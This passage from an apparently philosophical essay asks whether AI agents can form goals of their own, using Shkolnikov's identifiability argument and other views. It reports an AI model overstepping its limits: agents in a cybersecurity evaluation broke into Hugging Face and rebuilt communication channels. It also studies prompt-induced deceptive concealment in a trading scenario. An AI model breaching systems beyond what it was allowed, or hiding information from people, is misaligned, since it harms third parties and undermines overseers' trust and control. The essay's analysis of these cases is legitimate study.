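By June, 68% of the copies that began with the laptop might give up points for old computers and 9% for phones. Among the copies that began with the phone, the figures might be 12% and 61%. These numbers are invented too, but a goal that depended on the agent's own history would produce roughly this pattern. Both groups have the same prompt and weights, so those can't explain the difference in goals.

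Another group of agents could start with the phone but then receive the reports recorded from a laptop copy, regardless of their own actions. If about 65% of them came to favour old computers, the reports would be enough to produce the goal, and an operator could do so by sending the same reports. If only 20% did, the agents' own actions during those months would also have mattered.

Supporting old computers would still have to be more than a better way of maintaining the library. Suppose the developer announces that old computers are no longer part of the job. If the agent then stopped supporting them, that support would have been only a subgoal, even though it arose in an unusual way. There would be much stronger evidence of a new final goal if the agent kept supporting them at the expense of its score.

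With fixed weights, a model that reads a complete record is in the same state as one that produced it. A developer could therefore invent six months of notes, give them to a new copy and get the same goal on its first day as an agent that had written them over six months. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use a definition of authentic actions that excludes the products of "external manipulative or distorting influences". By that standard, only the agent with the real history could have an authentic goal, although both would behave identically. Nobody could tell them apart by examining the agents alone, so showing where a goal came from requires reliable records of who wrote what, which MJ Rathbun's operator didn't have.

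### The identifiability problem

Shkolnikov argues that a language model's behavior can't show whether it has an objective of its own. The model's training and input determine its response, apart from random sampling, which doesn't supply an objective. If the model pursues an objective, we can therefore explain this by what its training, its prompt or the surrounding program supplied. Adding an objective of the model's own changes none of the predictions. Statisticians would call this extra objective unidentifiable, because the explanation fits the data equally well with or without it.

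The paper, which is about deception, uses the term "emergence misattribution" for treating deceptive behaviour in a new setting as evidence that the model developed the strategy independently. Similarly, a person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script.

To find where such a strategy came from, Shkolnikov gave the trading system three prompts, each adding to the one before. The first gave only the system's role. The second added the goal of keeping the gains and a rule that naming an inside source would forfeit them. The third added an instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis.

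Spelling out this tactic increased the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, which suggests that the objective and the rule alone were not enough for the models to work it out. When the models could reason first, and Shkolnikov cut off their reasoning just before it revealed an answer, the increases were about 36 and 29 points.

This is good evidence that the prompt supplied much of the strategy in this setting. But any concealment that appeared without the tactic in the prompt might have come from training text, so it doesn't show that the model originated anything. Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and knows of no experiment that solves the identifiability problem and establishes agency from deceptive behaviour. The claim covers only evidence from deceptive behaviour, though the argument behind it would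 apply to other self-directed goals too.

Could any experiment solve the problem? Write G for the agent's goal, D for its training, p for its prompt, w for the world it acts in, including its users and operator, and ε for chance. For an agent with fixed weights,

G = F(D, p, w, ε)

The equation has no separate term for the agent's actions because they depend on the same four things. Every term on the right is either outside the agent or random. If a goal originates in the model only when nothing outside caused it, we know before running any experiment that it can't show a goal originating there. Much the same equation describes a person, with genes and upbringing in place of D and p.

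It is more useful to ask whether the agent's own activity led it to form this goal instead of another, and experiments can test this. Every copy in the coin-toss experiment has the same training, so training can't explain why one group favours laptops and the other phones. Similarly, a child's genes help to explain why she can learn a language, but not why she speaks Finnish instead of French.

Shkolnikov could answer that training may have taught the model a rule like "stand by the people you helped first". The agent's history would then only select among goals that training had already made available. This is a fair reply, and experiments probably can't rule it out completely, but they can limit how much such a rule explains. Researchers could remove everything about supporting old equipment from a small model's training text and see whether an agent built on that model still formed the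 goal. The filter would miss some text, and it wouldn't remove a general habit of loyalty. But with a rule as general as "be loyal to somebody", nearly all the content of the goal would still come from the agent's history.

The equation is harder to apply when the weights change. SEAL's model writes some of its own training data, so later values of D include the system's earlier output. A goal in such a system can come from both training and the agent's history, and researchers would have to trace who wrote each part of the data and who scored it.

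### Where the agent ends

Shkolnikov suggests removing the harness, meaning the agent loop and any code that changes the model's objective or makes it redo failed work. If the model then stops persisting, or its objectives change substantially without the prompts and checks, the objective came from outside the model. Continued persistence doesn't show that the objective came from the model itself, because a model with no objective also keeps producing text until it generates a stop marker.

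The point about persistence seems clearly right. But whether losing the goal shows that it came from outside depends on what we count as the agent. The harness usually maintains the memory, and an agent that lost its memory would also lose any goal it had formed from experience, as a person with severe amnesia might. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil treat what an individual has learned and achieved over time as part of what makes its behaviour its own.

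In the worked example, removing the memories mostly removed the goal. Under Shkolnikov's test, this is evidence for an external objective, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would expect the same result for a goal the agent had developed itself. They could accept every number in the table and still disagree about what it shows, so researchers need to decide beforehand whether they are testing the model alone or the model with its memory. Since the feedback-loop hypothesis is about the whole loop, it makes sense to count notes the agent wrote itself as part of the system, but not the operator's prompt or a checker that makes the agent try again.

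An assigned task can also lead to conduct that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, while pursuing their assigned task. Shkolnikov considers this strong evidence of capability and of a control risk, but not of malicious or deceptive agency, because the prompt supplied the objective and the harness kept the agents working.

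Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* likewise argues that the agents were serving an assigned goal. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by checking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. According to the article, a minority of the agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical and outside their task. These refusals may not show agency, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and stay within an agreed scope. The values behind the refusals may therefore have come from outside, just as the task did. Running the same evaluation on a version of the model without this training would help show whether the values came from it.

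The article also gives an example of a source that wiping the memory would miss. The agents lost their communication channels between training and the evaluation, but they rebuilt them from scratch because training had reinforced the behaviour.

### Do outside causes disqualify a goal?

Human goals, like human curiosity, have outside causes, so if an outside cause kept a goal from being one's own, people wouldn't have their own goals either. This is an obvious objection to the argument that AI systems don't have their own goals because people caused those goals.

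Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI systems can identify and pursue goals but can't be morally responsible, because they depend on the human goals and values in their design. Dependence alone doesn't seem enough to show this, because children also absorb values from adults and later become responsible for what they do. Perhaps the difference is that adults can come to reject what their parents taught them. If so, responsibility depends on what a system can do with the values it inherits, and a future system might be able to reject some.

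Shkolnikov's position is harder to defend against the objection. He suggests that even bacteria and Venus flytraps behave in ways organised by biological objectives and a persistent internal state that the environment doesn't fully specify. But evolution supplied those objectives, and it is unclear why they wouldn't be external if objectives from training are. An agent's notes after six months aren't fully specified by its environment either, since they depend partly on what it did. Shkolnikov thinks learning through interaction with the physical world might be necessary for agency in machines, because the inputs would no longer come entirely from a training program or harness. That could make a system's history richer, but it wouldn't remove outside causes, and he concedes that physical interaction may not be enough to create an objective.

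#### Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't face this difficulty, because they assume that every agent has some goals it didn't choose. They distinguish self-driven agents from authentic ones. A self-driving laboratory can design experiments, run them with robots and use the results to plan more, all without human feedback, but people still prescribe what it does. An authentic agent's behaviour depends on what it has experienced and learned as an individual. This excludes bacteria, whose reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are.

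Their model has three factors that influence what an agent does and which goals it forms:

- its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways it can act, including new ones it learns
- its external environment

The agent's actions and goals in turn change these factors. If we know what type of agent it is, we can predict the range of its likely behaviour, but its individual history determines where in that range it ends up. They call this "indeterminate determinability", a phrase from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. In the coin-toss experiment, we might be able to predict from the prompt and the model that the agent will come to favour some group of users, but not which group.

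The model is too easy a test for new end goals, though, because the capuchin monkey's new goal may only serve its old goal of finding food. Unpredictable behaviour isn't enough to show a new end goal either, since the random numbers in Liu's simulation also gave each agent its own path.

One proposed way forward combines the characters from Generative Agents with Coscientist, a system that uses GPT-4 to plan and carry out chemistry experiments. Coscientist can search the web, read documentation, run code and control laboratory equipment, but it starts each experiment afresh, so it has no lasting history. The characters have a history but can act only in their simulated town. A combined agent would have both a history and a way to affect the real world.

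MJ Rathbun came close to this description, but we still can't tell whether it had a goal of its own, so causal tests are needed even for agents built with this architecture. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also see a dilemma in the seed memory, the text such an agent would start with. Developers could use it to give the agent good values, but too many instructions could stunt its development as an individual.

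#### Martela

The philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that agents like Voyager already have functional free will. He means that we can't adequately explain their behaviour without assuming that they have goals, face alternatives and control what they do. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or escape physical causation.

The outside-causes objection doesn't weaken this view, because functional free will doesn't depend on where a goal came from. But for the same reason, having functional free will doesn't show that an agent's goals are self-directed. Voyager's designers told it to seek diverse discoveries. If they had told it to build the tallest possible tower, we would explain its behaviour by that goal instead, and it would have just as much functional free will. Martela could be right that Voyager has functional free will even if all its goals come from its prompt.

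#### Shea

Shea agrees that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but he regards those purposes as externally imposed. He says that purposes in nature arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and that this synergy is missing from current AI systems.

He doesn't think only living material could support such purposes, so his verdict would change if a machine's purposes arose in the same way. One natural reading is that the goal and the behaviour would have to sustain each other, as foraging keeps alive the animal that needs to forage. Suppose the library agent's work on old computers attracted donations that paid for its continued operation, and it kept doing the work partly because of those donations. That would be a small step in this direction, though its developer could still switch it off or rewrite its prompt. Shea also looks for unity of purpose in agents, but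 that wouldn't be enough, since an agent could have it while all its purposes came from a user.

The outside-causes objection doesn't refute Shea, since his distinction is about how purposes arise, not whether they have causes. A defender might add that a developer, unlike evolution, has purposes of its own to impose. But someone else's intention at the start doesn't seem to make a purpose external forever. People bred sheepdogs to herd, yet a collie that rounds up children isn't carrying out a shepherd's purpose. What keeps the purpose going now may matter more, and researchers can investigate that by changing the prompt, the memory and the other sources.

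Developers may prefer not to build a system that passes such tests. Shea sees an opportunity to make AI systems increasingly powerful tools while purposes still come only from living things. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, who are more optimistic about artificial agents, ask whether it would be better to build systems that are only self-driven and keep the safeguards appropriate to a tool.
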